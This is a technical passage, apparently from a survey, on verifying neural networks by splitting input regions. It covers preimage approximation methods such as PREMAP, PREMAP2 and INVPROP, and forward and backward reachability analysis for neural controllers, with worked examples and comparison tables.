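To estimate the missing volume in step 2, the program draws random points from the subregion and counts those in the preimage but outside the polytope. In the two-neuron example, cutting the unit square at x₁ = 1/2 raises the certified share from 44% to 59%. The left half is then missing an area of 0.08 and the right half 0.125, so PREMAP would cut the right half next. The order of cuts matters here, unlike in SIVIA, because the program stops at a certain total volume rather than a certain box width.

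SIVIA cuts a box along its longest side, whereas PREMAP tries a cut on every input and keeps the one that gives the largest estimated volume. Early polytopes are often empty, which would give every cut a score of zero, so the score also gives partial credit to points that narrowly miss the polytope. On the control tasks, this change halved the average computing time for inner approximations. When cutting on an activation, PREMAP chooses the neuron that divides the sample points most evenly.

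The program adjusts the slopes in step 4 by gradient ascent. It maximises a smooth substitute for the number of points inside a polytope, because that count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. After an activation split adds an inequality such as z ≤ 0, the program can also add βz to the lower bound, with β ≥ 0. This term is never positive on the piece, so the bound remains valid, and a suitable β can cancel errors from earlier layers.

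The next table shows inner approximations for the largest input region tested in each task. The first four rows use input splits and the last uses activation splits.

| Task | Inputs that vary | Hidden neurons | Polytopes | Share of preimage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four quarters | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 |
| Collision avoidance | 3 | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 × 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 30.6 |
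| Guiding an aircraft to its leader | 8 | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 |
| Handwritten digit, each pixel changed by up to 0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 |

The targets were 90% in the first two rows and 75% in the others. In the last row, the program reached only 16.5% without the multipliers β.

### Proved polytopes and sampled volumes

In exact arithmetic, the linear bounds guarantee that every input in an inner polytope satisfies the requirement. PREMAP uses random points only to guide the search and to estimate how much of the preimage the polytopes cover. A poor sample can make it choose a bad cut or stop too early, but doesn't affect the guarantee.

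This distinction matters when the volume is the result. Zhang and colleagues also use PREMAP to verify statements such as "the controller pushes left for at least 90% of these inputs". Their soundness proof assumes exact volumes, but the printed algorithm uses the sampled estimate. For the pole on a cart, PREMAP reached 90.0% after 12.1 seconds and accepted the statement. With 10,000 sample points, for example, an estimate near 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 89.8%. Stopping as soon as the estimate reaches the target makes such an error more likely. In few dimensions, one could compute the polytopes' volumes exactly at the end.

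Another test used an image of a digit whose pixels could each change by up to 0.04. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, could not determine within its time limit whether the classification was always correct. In 3 seconds, PREMAP found two polytopes that covered an estimated 100% of the region, based on sampling. Full coverage would prove that the classification is always correct, but sampling cannot rule out a small gap between the polytopes.

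Activation splits in deeper layers need more care because z is no longer a linear function of the input. Zhang and colleagues separate the two pieces with a plane between a lower and an upper linear bound on z. The resulting polytopes are disjoint, but some inputs may be on the wrong side. Suppose that z lies between x − 0.2 and x + 0.2 and that the requirement is 0.1 − ReLU(z) ≥ 0, which holds wherever z < 0. Using the lower bound to describe the piece where z < 0 gives x ≤ 0.2. This includes x = 0.1, where z may be 0.3 and the requirement may fail. Using the upper bound gives x ≤ −0.2, which is safe but leaves out some valid inputs.

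### Probabilities with guaranteed bounds

Boetius, Leue and Sutter bound, without sampling, the probability that a network's output satisfies a requirement when its input follows a known distribution. Much like SIVIA, their algorithm cuts the input region into boxes and accepts or rejects whole boxes, using linear bounds to decide. The total probability of the accepted boxes is a lower bound, and 1 minus the total probability of the rejected boxes is an upper bound. In the two-neuron example, with uniformly distributed inputs and 10 × 10 boxes, the bounds are 0.45 and 0.55, and the true probability is 0.5.

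Unlike a confidence interval, which can miss the true value, such bounds are certain to hold. They can also prove statements about several probabilities. One common test of fairness requires the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. If the first rate is between 0.564 and 0.574 and the second is between 0.678 and 0.688, dividing the intervals gives a ratio between about 0.82 and 0.85, so the network passes.

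On a set of aircraft collision avoidance problems, the algorithm by Boetius and colleagues took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program, SpaceScanner. It also took less than a minute to solve fairness problems that another program, FairSquare, could not solve in 15 minutes. However, the algorithm splits only on inputs, which limits it to problems with few inputs.

### INVPROP: using the output constraint to tighten the bounds

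The bounds l and u on each neuron normally have to hold for every input in the box. For an outer approximation, they only have to hold for inputs in the preimage. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) uses this to tighten the bounds. Its algorithm, INVPROP, chooses a direction c and computes a lower bound on c·x over all inputs that satisfy the output constraint. Each bound gives a half-space that contains the whole preimage, and intersecting the half-spaces from several directions gives a polytope that also contains it.

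Computing the exact minimum would require mixed-integer programming, with a binary variable for the sign of each unstable neuron. INVPROP replaces the neurons with their linear bounds and gives the output constraint a multiplier γ ≥ 0. Any such γ yields a valid bound, so INVPROP can improve the bound by gradient ascent on a graphics processor, without a linear programming solver.

It then repeats the calculation with the improved bounds. In the two-neuron example, the first round shows that d = x₁ − x₂ is at least −1/3 on the preimage. The first neuron's input therefore lies in [−1/3, 1] instead of [−1, 1], which tightens its upper line. If the current bound is d ≥ −a, the new upper line and the requirement give

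(d + a)/(1 + a) + d ≥ 0, so d ≥ −a/(2 + a).

The bounds in successive rounds are −1/3, −1/7, −1/15 and −1/31. They converge to the exact value, 0, without splitting. The same calculation for f(x) ≤ 0 encloses the complement of the preimage, so the inputs outside that enclosure form an inner approximation. After three rounds, this certifies every input with d > 1/15, or 87% of the preimage.

This works so well because the preimage and its complement are both convex here. In general, a single polytope cannot exclude a hole or a gap between separate parts of a preimage, so INVPROP also has to be combined with splitting. Its improved bounds require a lot of computation for deep networks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the computation grows with the square of the number of layers if the program refines every layer, compared with linear growth for PREMAP.

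Kotha and colleagues used INVPROP to bound the states from which a neural controller would steer a simple moving object into an obstacle. Their outer approximations were more than 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work and took 2.5 times less computation. For a six-dimensional model of a quadrotor, they were 257 times tighter and 3.3 times faster to compute. The algorithm also helps with ordinary verification, because to prove that no input is misclassified, a verifier only has to consider inputs whose output would be wrong. With this restriction, α,β-CROWN verified more properties on several benchmarks, including one with a network of 167,000 neurons.

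On the task with four quarters, INVPROP was faster than PREMAP and gave slightly tighter outer approximations. PREMAP did better on the larger controllers. For the aircraft that has to join its leader, INVPROP's outer approximation was still 88% larger than the preimage after six minutes, while PREMAP's was 23% larger after 9 seconds. For the pole on a cart, INVPROP's approximation was tighter but took longer, with an excess of 12% after 225 seconds, compared with 24% after 6 seconds for PREMAP. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

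### PREMAP2

In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) wanted to apply PREMAP to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. These networks have far more neurons than fully connected networks of similar size. The researchers' version, PREMAP2, concentrates on activation splits.

After each split, it propagates the new inequality backward to earlier layers and to the inputs. This is the backward step of a contractor, with linear bounds in place of intervals. For example, if a neuron's input is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 on the unit square, the inactive side requires x₁ < 1/2, which halves the box. In the two-neuron example, this step has no effect because x₁ ≥ x₂ doesn't narrow the range of either input.

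PREMAP2 also chooses neurons differently. It selects them mainly by how much error their linear approximations cause, because dividing the sample points evenly does not necessarily improve the bounds. Björklund and colleagues tested ten scores and settled on a weighted sum of four, each measuring this error in a different way.

PREMAP drew its sample points once, so each split left fewer in each piece. PREMAP2 draws new ones when needed and also computes confidence intervals for the volumes. With 2,000 points, these intervals were less than one percentage point wide in most tests. Users can also weight the points to represent inputs that are not equally likely.

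To save computation, the program also skips the optimisation for any piece that contains no sample point from the preimage. This is safe for an inner approximation, although it may certify fewer inputs. If all the sample points in a piece lie on the same side of several neurons, the program fixes the signs of all these neurons at once. In the two-neuron example, it would fix the second neuron's sign straight after the first. An outer approximation must still keep the side without sample points, since that side may contain part of the preimage.

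PREMAP2 defines each piece by the neuron's actual sign instead of a plane that approximates it. This avoids the problem with deeper layers described above, but the pieces may have bends and need not be polytopes.

With activation splits and a limit of ten minutes, the two versions found these inner approximations:

| Task | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 90.5% in 3.9 s | 96.4% in 0.8 s |
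| Landing on the moon | 48.8% in 600 s | 75.0% in 30 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 26.6% in 600 s | 77.6% in 21 s |
| Guiding an aircraft to its leader | 0% in 600 s | 46.5% in 596 s |

Removing one improvement at a time showed that the new choice of neurons and the shortcuts helped most. The backward step helped only a little because it takes time to run, especially in convolutional networks.

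A harder test used traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, in which a rectangular patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours. The aim was to find 90% of the patches for which the network still recognises the sign, or to enclose them with an excess of at most 10%. The next table shows how many cases each program finished in ten minutes, excluding cases that needed no splits.

| Network and approximation | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | Boetius and colleagues |
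|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, inner | 32% | 79% | 4% |
| Convolutional, inner | 30% | 68% | 5% |
| Fully connected, outer | 4% | 61% | 0% |
| Convolutional, outer | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Björklund and colleagues first had to adapt PREMAP to convolutional networks for this comparison.

They also compared PREMAP2 with the method of Boetius and colleagues on a network with two hidden neurons that predicts high incomes from three variables. PREMAP2 split on both neurons, which makes the set of inputs exact, but it still estimates the set's volume from samples. Over several runs, it gave an average probability of 0.584 for women and 0.695 for men, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.015. Both averages are slightly above the other method's guaranteed intervals, which are the ones used in the fairness example above, 0.564 to 0.574 for women and 0.678 to 0.688 for men.

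For a larger network with five inputs and 15 hidden neurons, the guaranteed intervals were still wide after ten minutes. PREMAP2 finished in about 35 seconds, with averages of 0.511 to 0.532 for women and 0.669 to 0.685 for men. Björklund and colleagues conclude that this network always violates a parity threshold of 0.15. If the threshold applies to the difference between the groups, as their account of the smaller network suggests, these averages do not show whether the network violates it, because the difference could be anywhere from 0.137 to 0.174.

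### Enumerated preimages in training

An approximate preimage can also be useful without any guarantee. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a network V that marks safe states of a machine. Under a fixed controller, every state with V(x) ≤ 0 must be permitted and must lead to a next state that also has V ≤ 0, so the marked region is an invariant set.

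The states that break these rules form a preimage, which training has to make empty. An earlier method follows gradients to find violations one at a time and can miss whole regions. Clement and colleagues instead fit many random decision trees to sampled states, and each tree divides the space into boxes. They keep the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violations, sample new states from those boxes, check each state and train V on the real violations. A badly chosen box therefore only wastes samples. When the program finds no more violations, a mixed-integer solver tries to prove that none exist.

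The next table gives averages over three runs. The share is the proportion of truly safe states in the certified region.

| Task | State variables | Gradient search | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% in 219 s | 97.4% in 108 s |
| Vehicle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 94.3% in 5,793 s | 94.6% in 1,287 s |
| Small racing car | 4 | none in 9,000 s | 61.6% in 1,729 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% in 8,326 s | 45.0% in 1,970 s |
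| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% in 7,955 s | 69.9% in 1,732 s |

The times for gradient search varied greatly between runs, and for the robot arm their standard deviation was larger than their average. Replacing the boxes with uniform random samples produced no certificate for the arm within 5,000 rounds of training, while enumeration produced one in about 2,100.

Boxes also fit poorly in the example of the pole on a cart, because the violations there have curved edges. Clement and colleagues suggest using slanted boxes or polyhedra instead. As with the lane-keeping car in the previous section, their proofs apply only to a network that imitates the machine.

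### Splitting on inputs or on activations

For control problems with few inputs, cutting on an input usually requires fewer pieces. Zhang and colleagues compared the two options on small input regions, with a target of 75%.

| Task | Inputs | Polytopes, input splits | Polytopes, activation splits | Time, input splits (s) | Time, activation splits (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 3 | 106 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
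| Landing on the moon | 8 | 36 | 134 | 35.1 | 14.2 |
| Aircraft joining its leader | 8 | 2 | 226 | 3.6 | 34.9 |

One cut on an input can make many neurons stable at once, because it narrows the range of everything that depends on that input. A cut on a neuron's activation is sure to stabilise only that neuron. But PREMAP takes longer to choose each input cut because it tries them all, and for the moon landing this extra time outweighed the benefit of having fewer pieces.

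Choosing neurons better narrows this difference but does not always eliminate it. On the larger region for the pole on a cart, PREMAP2 took 21 seconds with activation splits, while the original PREMAP took 31 seconds with input splits. For the aircraft, PREMAP reached 75% in 183 seconds with input splits, while PREMAP2 reached only 46.5% after ten minutes on the same region. The tests may have used different hardware, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

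Splitting boxes is harder with hundreds of inputs. Halving every side of a box makes 2⁸ = 256 pieces with eight inputs, but about 10²³⁶ with 784, one for each pixel of an image. Halving the range of only one pixel barely changes the bounds. Choosing which pixel to split is also difficult, because the program has to compute two polytopes for each of the 784 pixels, which can exceed a graphics processor's memory.

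The number of pieces that activation splitting needs depends instead on the number of unstable neurons. If k neurons are unstable, 2ᵏ pieces are always enough for an exact answer, and a good approximation often needs far fewer. Many neurons are stable if the input region is small. In the convolutional network for traffic signs, the first layer has 28,800 neurons, but a patch of 3 × 3 pixels affects at most 800 of them, and the others receive a constant input. Patches near the centre of an image are harder than patches in a corner, probably because they leave more neurons unstable. For a handwritten digit, PREMAP covered 86% of the preimage in 6 seconds for a 7 × 7 patch in the corner, but only 43% after more than eight minutes for a 4 × 4 patch in the centre.

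Input splitting did badly on small patches too, although they have few inputs by the standards of image recognition. A 3 × 3 patch in colour has 27 inputs, and halving the range of each one makes 134 million pieces. The poor results of Boetius and colleagues' program on the traffic signs are consistent with this, although the program also differs from PREMAP2 in accepting only whole boxes.

Activation splitting eventually becomes exact only if the activation function is piecewise linear, as ReLU is. For the hyperbolic tangent, fixing the sign of a neuron's input still leaves a curve to approximate. Networks that use it, such as the one for turbulent flow in the previous section, therefore need the input region split into smaller and smaller parts, which narrows the ranges of their neurons.

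## Splitting the input region in reachability analysis

Set inversion looks for the inputs that produce required outputs. Reachability analysis instead starts from a set of inputs and encloses every output that a function can produce from them, as ImageSp did for a robot's motion. For a neural network, the result can prove that no input in the set leads to an unsafe output. If the network steers a machine, repeating the calculation at each time step can enclose all the machine's future states.

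Like SIVIA, programs for reachability analysis cut the input region into boxes and enclose the outputs of each box. SIVIA labels every input box and returns the labelled boxes, whereas a reachability program returns the union of the enclosures in the output space. It cuts a box only to tighten that union, and can discard each input box once it has enclosed the box's outputs.

### From a uniform grid to guided splitting

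In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) cut the input region into equal cubes. They run the network at the centre of each cube, then bound how far the output can move from that value while the input stays in the cube. They call this distance the maximum sensitivity and compute it layer by layer, using the largest change in any neuron of one layer as the limit on the change in every input to the next. The union of the resulting output cubes contains every possible output.

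This works for any activation function that never decreases. However, a single limit for a whole layer is looser than interval bounds, which keep a separate interval for each neuron. The number of cubes also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

*Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* reduces this number by first running the network on sample inputs. Let S be the smallest box around the sampled outputs. If the enclosure for an input box lies inside S, cutting that box cannot shrink the final output box, which must contain S. The program therefore bisects only boxes whose enclosures extend beyond S, down to a width of ε. The idea comes from the Moore–Skelboe algorithm, an interval method for optimisation in which a good value found in one box also reduces the work needed in others. Poor samples lead to more cuts, but the union of the enclosures still contains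 every output because every input box contributes its enclosure.

On [0, 2], the outputs of the earlier network N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) fill [0, 1], but interval bounds give [−2, 2]. Suppose the samples include x = 0 and x = 1, so S is [0, 1]. After the first cut, the left half has the enclosure [0, 1] and needs no further work. The right half has the enclosure [−1, 2], so the program cuts it again. From then on, only the boxes next to x = 1 and x = 2 have enclosures that extend beyond S.

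| Width of smallest boxes | Union of enclosures | Enclosures computed, uniform grid | Enclosures computed, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | [−0.125, 1.125] | 16 | 13 |
| 1/64 | [−0.016, 1.016] | 128 | 25 |
| 1/512 | [−0.002, 1.002] | 1,024 | 37 |

The small boxes cluster where the output is largest or smallest and the bounds are loose. When SIVIA was used to find inputs with an output of at least 0.6, its small boxes clustered around x = 0.6 and x = 1.4 instead.

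The 2020 paper compares guided splitting with the uniform method on a network that predicts the position of a robot's hand from two joint angles, each between 60° and 120°. With a tolerance of 0.01, both methods enclosed the hand's position in the same box, which lies inside the permitted region. The uniform method used 16,384 input boxes and took 4.4 seconds, while the guided method used 397 and took 0.14 seconds. The guided method computed 793 enclosures in total, including those for the larger boxes it bisected along the way.

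Guided splitting tightens only the outer limits of the output set. If the unsafe outputs lie in a gap between two groups of safe ones, the program may leave unsplit a box whose enclosure covers the gap. The printed algorithm also contains an error. When it reaches a box of width ε whose enclosure still extends beyond S, it ends the whole run and leaves that enclosure out of the union. A program has to include the enclosure to keep the guarantee.

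### The greedy variant

The guided method takes boxes from a list in no particular order, so it can spend a long time on one part of the region. Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, use a greedy method that always cuts the box whose enclosure extends furthest beyond the sampled outputs. In the one-input example, suppose we compare this with a version that uses a stack and takes the upper half first, and stop both after 13 enclosures, before any box reaches the tolerance. The stack version gives the union [−0.03, 1.5], because it has worked only on the boxes near x = 2. The greedy version gives [−0.125, 1.125].

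Their program can also tighten other output shapes, such as the convex hull, or only the outputs' lower bounds. It accepts different methods for enclosing the outputs, including linear bound propagation.

In one test, each method had two seconds to enclose the outputs of the same random network, which had two inputs, 50 hidden neurons and two outputs. The greedy method with linear bounds used 280 boxes, and its convex hull had 1.8% more area than the true hull. Based on the percentage improvements that Everett and colleagues report, the excess was about 9% for the guided method with linear bounds and 36% with interval bounds. An adaptive version first grows one large box while its enclosure stays within the sampled range, then splits only the rest of the region. It used 275 boxes and had the same error as the greedy method.

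A second test limited each method to 100 bound computations. The next table gives the average excess area, as a multiple of the true area, for ten small networks with one hidden layer and ten deep ones.

| Bounds | Splitting | Small, box | Small, convex hull | Deep, box | Deep, convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | none | 77.7 | 9.06 | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 107,000 |
| Interval | guided | 4.06 | 1.49 | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 21,000 |
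| Interval | greedy | 3.44 | 1.44 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 19,300 |
| Linear | none | 3.29 | 1.55 | 242,000 | 574 |
| Linear | guided | 0.012 | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.191 |
| Linear | greedy | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.118 | 0.165 |

The type of bound matters much more than the order of the cuts. For the small networks, a single linear bound is about as tight as 100 interval bounds, and for the deep networks, interval bounds remain useless even with splitting. The greedy order is usually better, but for the box around the small networks' outputs, it had four times the error of the guided method.

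Tighter bounds can also make a robot less conservative. Everett and colleagues simulated a robot that chose its actions by their worst-case value, given uncertainty about another robot's position. With the greedy method, it reached its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9 and still avoided a collision.

### Yes or no

Often the user does not need the output set, only to know whether every input in a region meets a requirement. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, wrote a program called ReluVal for this question. It starts with the whole region and processes each box as follows:

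1. Enclose the outputs. If the enclosure satisfies the requirement, the box needs no more work.
2. Otherwise, run the network at a sample point, normally the midpoint of the box. If the output violates the requirement, report this input and stop.
3. Otherwise, bisect the box and process both halves.

Step 1 is SIVIA's test for an inner box. Step 2 replaces the test for an outer box, which requires every point in the box to fail. Step 2 needs only one failing point, because that is enough to show that the property does not hold throughout the region. If the search stops there, the user gets one bad input rather than a description of all of them. ReluVal can also keep splitting after a violation to find safe parts of the region, which brings it closer to SIVIA.

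In an example from the paper, a network with inputs x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5] has two hidden neurons, which compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output is the first minus the second, and it must not exceed 20. Interval bounds give [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove this. Cutting y at 3 gives output bounds of [2, 16] and [6, 20], so both boxes satisfy the limit. Cutting x at 5 instead would leave an upper bound of 21 on one of the boxes.

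ReluVal scores each side of the box by multiplying its length by the largest possible slope of the output with respect to that input, then cuts the side with the highest score. The output here is x + 2y, so x scores 2 × 1 = 2 and y scores 4 × 2 = 8. ReluVal doesn't need to cut this box, though, because it carries formulas through the network where it can, an early form of linear bound propagation. It obtains x + 2y, whose exact range is [6, 16]. When the sign of a neuron's input is uncertain, it may have to replace a formula with numeric bounds, and then it needs to split.

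If some input clearly violates the requirement, so do all inputs close enough to it. Repeated bisection eventually produces a box containing only such inputs, and its midpoint is a counterexample. But if the largest output exactly equals the limit, the program may never find a proof or a counterexample. ReluVal therefore stops after a set number of rounds.

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on 45 aircraft collision avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It settled all 15 properties and was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex, then a leading verifier, which used a logical solver. It proved one property within four hours, while Reluplex had found no answer after five days. ReluVal rounds its bounds outwards, and Wang and colleagues found that some of the counterexamples from Reluplex came from rounding errors. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs,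 ReluVal could prove only 39.4% of 5,000 images safe against small changes to every pixel.

### Following a machine forward

A neural feedback loop is a machine controlled by a neural network that takes the machine's state as input. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) enclose the states such a machine can reach, one step at a time. The machine is safe if no enclosure touches a forbidden region, and it is guaranteed to reach its goal if the last enclosure lies inside the goal.

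Reachability bounds can become very loose if they ignore the relation between the state and the control. Suppose that the next state is x + u, that the network computes u = −x/2, and that x starts in [−1, 1]. The state then halves at every step. But a program that bounds the control separately gets u in [−0.5, 0.5] and a next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, its interval is [−57.7, 57.7], while the true one is about [−0.001, 0.001]. Linear bounds keep u as a function of x and give the exact interval here.

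For larger starting regions, Everett and colleagues cut the region into pieces, follow each piece through all the steps and take the union of the results. Compared with an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, this gave one-fifth of the error in 1/150 of the computing time. They also analysed a model with 270 state variables, but splitting helps little at that size.

Splitting also helps little when the possible paths fork. Suppose a robot drives towards an obstacle, and the network steers it above the obstacle from some starting points and below it from others. A single box around all its later positions may contain the obstacle, even though the robot always misses it. The cuts in the starting region would have to follow the network's decision boundary exactly to avoid this.

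### Starting from the obstacle

Backward reachability avoids the fork by computing which states lead into the obstacle. If f is the complete feedback loop and T is a target set, the states that enter T in one step form the preimage f⁻¹(T), also called the backprojection set. Computing this set is a set inversion problem, and Björklund and colleagues also describe it as a variant of the preimage problem. The backprojection set lies inside the predecessor set of T, which contains every state that some permitted control would take into T, whether or not the network chooses that control.

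A program cannot simply run the network backwards. If a ReLU neuron returns 0, its input could have been any number up to 0, and many weight matrices have no inverse. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) therefore introduced a method that uses only forward bounds. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, improved it. For linear models, each step back in time works as follows:

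1. Ignore the network and find a box around all the states from which some permitted control leads into the target.
2. Compute linear bounds on the network's control over that box, or over smaller pieces of it.
3. Use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which a control within these bounds leads into the target.

The result is a box that contains every state from which the network steers the machine into the target. When the target is an obstacle, this outer approximation is useful because no starting state leads to a collision if the starting region does not touch the box. When the target is a goal, one needs an inner approximation, which contains only states that are guaranteed to reach the goal.

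For example, suppose that the true next state is x/2, that bounds on a network place it between x/2 − 0.1 and x/2 + 0.1, and that T is [1, 2].

| Set | Condition | States |
|---|---|---|
| Outer approximation | some next state within the bounds is in T | [1.8, 4.2] |
| Exact set | the true next state is in T | [2, 4] |
| Inner approximation | every next state within the bounds is in T | [2.2, 3.8] |

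If T is an obstacle, a machine that starts in [0, 1.7] is safe for one step. The inner approximation cannot prove this, because it also excludes x = 2.1, from which the machine would collide. If T is a goal, a machine that starts in [2.2, 3.8] is guaranteed to reach it. The outer approximation cannot prove arrival, because it also includes x = 1.9, from which the machine would miss the goal.

### How the error grows over several steps

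A program can look further back by using the box from one step as the target for the next, but each new box then includes the excess from the last. Suppose the feedback loop rotates the plane by 45° at every step and the target is an upright square of area 4. The exact set always has area 4, but the smallest upright box around it has area 8 after one step back. Using that box as the target for the second step back gives a box of area 16.

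Alternatively, the equations for all the steps can be kept and a box computed only at the end. In this example, two steps make a rotation by 90°, so the final box is exact. However, each linear program becomes larger. Rober and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model with two state variables, position and speed. The final box was 25.5 times as large as the smallest box around the true set with separate steps, and 5.7 times as large with combined steps. Both versions took about 0.8 seconds. Adding a refinement pass to the separate steps reduced the factor to 4.0 but took 1.4 seconds.

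Splitting tightens the network bounds in step 2. Rober and colleagues use samples to choose where to split, much as in forward analysis. They draw random states, put a box around those that reach the target, and repeatedly split the piece that extends furthest from this box. In 2 seconds, this reached the lowest error they could obtain with even a very fine grid. A uniform grid of 12 × 12 pieces was still less accurate after 5 seconds. Some error always remained because the method encloses the states at each step in a single box, and a path can pass through a corner of that box that is outside the true set.

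On the problem with the forking paths, forward analysis took 0.5 seconds but could not prove that the robot was safe, while backward analysis proved it in 2 seconds.

For nonlinear models, Rober and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, which represents a ReLU network exactly but requires piecewise-linear bounds on the machine's motion. They proved that a nonlinear version of the robot was safe for nine steps, and the sets also revealed a weakness in the controller. The network output the robot's heading as an angle from 0 to 2π, with both ends pointing right. It had learned angles near 0 just above a certain line and near 2π just below it. Because the network's output is continuous, it must pass through π in between, where it sends the robot left, into the obstacle. The starting region was on the other side of the obstacle, so the proof still held.

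Their largest test was a linear model of a quadrotor with six state variables. A uniform grid needed five pieces per variable, or 15,625 in total, and took 1,365 seconds. Guided splitting needed 750 pieces and took 28 seconds. The planned horizon was six steps, but one was enough because the first backward set lay entirely inside the obstacle set. Any state that leads into the obstacle set is therefore already in it, so a quadrotor that starts outside cannot enter while it stays within the region the model covers. Because this favourable case needed only one step, it does not show how quickly errors would build up over six steps with six variables.

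### The scale in 2026

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still reports that no scalable algorithm solves the backward problem directly. Its method first encloses the backward set in a box by minimising and maximising each state variable. To get an inner approximation, it then looks for the largest part of that box whose forward enclosure lies inside the target. SIVIA uses the same condition to accept an inner box.

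Methods that pave the state space finely are still limited to a few variables. The 2026 examples of Ye and colleagues, for instance, have two.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, handled ten state variables without splitting, but they proved a different property. They trained a quadrotor controller together with a measure of distance between states, then proved that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially in this distance, as long as the trajectories and the shortest paths between them stay inside a certain ten-dimensional region. Linear bounds over the whole region enclose each entry of a 10 × 10 matrix in an interval, and checking 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matrices completes the proof. Training and certification took less than ten minutes.

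The result has no fixed time horizon, but it does not prove that the quadrotor stays in the region or avoids an obstacle. The number of matrices also doubles with each added state variable, so a model with 30 variables would need about a billion checks.
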